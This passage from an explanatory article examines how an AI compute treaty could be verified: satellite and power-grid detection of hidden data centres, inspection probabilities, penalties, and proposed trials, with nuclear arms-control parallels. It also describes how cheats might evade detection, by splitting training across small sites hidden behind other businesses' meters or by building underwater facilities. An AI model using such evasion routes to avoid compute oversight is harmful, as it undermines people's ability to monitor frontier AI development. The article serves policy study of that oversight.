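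The required coverage will probably rise over time. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so the limit has to come down. Rules on how people use finished models would be even harder to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that checks on inference would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster, because inference needs relatively few chips.

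### Looking for undeclared data centres

Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspected the sites Iraq had declared. Iraq was also running a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Janet Egan of CNAS, interviewed alongside Fist, says the IAEA then changed its rules so that inspectors could look harder for undeclared activity.

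AI verification faces the same problem. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) distinguishes correctness, meaning that known chips are doing only what their owners declared, from completeness, meaning that the verifier knows about all the chips. Attestation and reruns of training help with correctness, but they can't find an undeclared data centre.

Sales records are a good start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has placed only 15% of the chips in identified data centres, although it looked only for large ones.

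Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this method reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, based on one test of an automated classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

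### Following the electricity

A cheat could also spread a training run across many small sites, each training its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanging updates with the others over the internet. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters smaller than 16 H100s unregistered, so Parshall asked whether electricity records could reveal sites of about that size.

With cooling, 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less at night. In a sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had a load as flat as a chip site's would be. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each using perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering its lines with the power recorded on customers' meters,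 and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A cheat could avoid this by putting the chips behind the meter of a much larger business. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 H100s, and calculates how many random visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years:

| Size of training run | Hidden 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year |
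|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

By the same batch calculation, two years of visits for 10²⁶ FLOP would cover about 2.3% of the candidate sites, with about a 5% chance (0.977¹³¹) of missing all 131 hidden sites. The largest violation is the easiest to find. For comparison, America's workplace-safety regulator makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

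The treaty's memory limit would also help. Each site has to hold a full copy of the model, so a cheater who stayed within the limit would have to train a smaller model for longer, and would need 298 sites instead of 131 to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

The table assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always recognises the chips. If inspectors recognised them only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. Parshall also assumes that the grid data have not been falsified, which is reasonable when a government is policing companies on its own territory. But a government checking a rival would depend on the rival's utilities for that data.

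### People who might talk

Hidden sites need staff. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s need about one hands-on repair a year, so 130 sites would occupy one or two technicians full-time. Electricians, internet providers and the host businesses' own workers might also notice something odd. Any of these people could become a whistleblower. MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that whistleblowers would be most useful to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways of getting such information. Whistleblowers would presumably face the greatest risk in the countries where inspectors most need them.

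Spending can also expose violations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B under the MIRI treaty would cost about $441 million, and proposes auditing organisations that seem to be splitting up their purchases to avoid attention.

Cheats might hide data centers in more exotic places, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers this unlikely but possible for a rich state. Cooling would be easy, but repairs would be very hard. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and engineers often fix network faults by unplugging parts and plugging them back in. Heat from a working underwater site would be hard to detect, so inspectors would have a better chance of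 finding the site during construction, when the builders would need one of the world's 60 or so cable-laying ships.

### From an alert to a penalty

Most alerts will be false if violations are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system tests 2,000 data centres once a month and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones each time. It will produce about 240 false alarms a year. If two data centres are cheating, inspectors will spend nearly all their time on innocent ones and may stop taking alerts seriously. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS already has too little money and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough.

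How often the system has to succeed depends on the penalty. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections. A rational cheat will hold back only if:

- chance of punishment > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

To deter a smuggler who stands to gain $4 million and risks a $1 million fine, the chance of punishment must exceed 80%. With a $16 million fine, it must exceed only 20%. Detection alone is not enough, because a system that flags 80% of violations punishes only 20% of them if a quarter of those alerts lead to a penalty.

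The law on chip smuggling is patchy. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers aren't liable for what resellers do unless they know a reseller intends to divert the chips. BIS can fine foreign resellers on its own, but the United States can prosecute them only if it can take them into custody, usually by extradition.

Under a treaty, a state also has to be willing to accuse another of a violation. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties and finds that states tend not to request challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site, when the suspect has a powerful ally. The paper therefore proposes that anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically. This would remove the need for an accuser, but governments would accept it only if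 false alarms were rare. In the example above, automatic triggering would lead to 240 unwelcome visits a year.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, suggests that the parties should agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. Otherwise they would have to settle both questions during a crisis, with the accused party taking part.

### Measuring the system's performance

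Researchers still disagree about how well exposure-notification apps worked, partly because few governments defined success beforehand or collected the data to measure it. Success would be harder to measure for hardware verification, because people who caught COVID-19 often took a test, whereas smugglers don't report their own violations. The number of violations caught is a poor measure, since it would be zero both if the system deterred everyone and if it didn't work.

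Parshall's target of a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a 10²⁶ FLOP run within two years is a good model for defining success. Because it specifies a size, a deadline and a probability, people can argue about whether it is strict enough and test whether the system meets it.

Inspectors could test the system by planting violations. They could move a few of their own chips, or arrange for a cooperative data centre to run forbidden work, without telling the staff who watch for alerts. If the system caught all of 60 such tests, the inspectors could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of violations of that kind. Real violators may use methods that the test designers did not think of.

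Comparing the results of two independent methods can also help estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose pings find 60 diverted batches and random inspections find 40, with 20 batches on both lists. Inspections found a third of the batches that pings found (20 of 60). If they also found a third of all diverted batches, the total is about 120, and both methods missed about 40. The true total would be higher if smugglers who were good at fooling pings were also good at fooling inspectors.

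False alarms are easier to count. Kimpson reports both the number of false alarms per hour and the share of time the power-cable detector spent in alarm. Both are useful because one alarm that lasts all day causes different problems for inspectors than 50 short ones.

Publishing these rates needn't expose anybody. An inspectorate could follow each alert to its outcome, which studies of the British app could not do. It could give every alert a case number, record what the investigation found, and publish only totals, including the numbers of checks made, false alarms, confirmed violations and planted tests caught. Figures for countries with only one or two data centres would have to be combined with their neighbours'. The inspectorate should probably not publish a detection rate for each method, because that would show smugglers which one to attack.

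### Who wants to run trials

According to the UN's brief on verification, experts' estimates of what hardware checks between rival states would take range from "two years and tens of millions of dollars" to "impossible". Trials are the obvious way to narrow that range. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort.

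The most detailed plan comes from IFP, which proposed in 2026 that the US government and industry form a consortium to build and test verification technology. The consortium would lend researchers expensive AI hardware and offer prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as telling training from inference. It would also build a pilot data centre, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat its verification system.

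The best idea in the plan is a contest in breaking agreements and detecting violations. Each team would get a cluster of less than 1 megawatt, run real AI work on it and sign mock agreements with the other teams. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught and to teams that proved another team had broken one. This would test the system against people looking for its weakest point, which CSET's cost simulation could not do. But a cluster of that size would hold fewer than 1,000 H100s, so the contest would provide little evidence about finding hidden data centres.

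Fist has suggested a friendlier trial in which OpenAI and Anthropic check each other's training runs in a shared data centre. He thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide are working on the engineering, so the lack of staff may delay trials as much as the lack of money.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, and each visit would also have been an opportunity to spy.

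Suppose, for illustration, that one suspicious tremor in ten was a secret test. Three random inspections would have had a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven a 52% chance. Neither number comes close to guaranteeing detection. Daley argues that three and seven were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that seismologists could not have determined the right number. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

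Egan recalls that doubts raised by a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, slowed progress towards a test ban. The science of detecting tests later improved, and a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations has since detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. IFP wants an effort for AI modelled on Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting nuclear tests.

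However, a training run sends out no signal comparable to the tremors from an underground explosion, which can be detected thousands of kilometres away. A closer parallel may be the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched everything that left. An X-ray scanner measured each missile's diameter, which was enough to identify a banned type without revealing the rest of the design. Only a handful of plants make advanced AI chips, so inspectors there could count every new one, but they would still have to find the 20 million or so that already exist.

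Foreign inspectors would have few chances to find hidden sites. The United States and Russia made 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, inspectors searching Parshall's 235,000 candidate sites for 131 hidden ones would have about a 2% chance of finding any within two years. So each government would have to search its own territory, and its rival would have to decide how much to trust the result.
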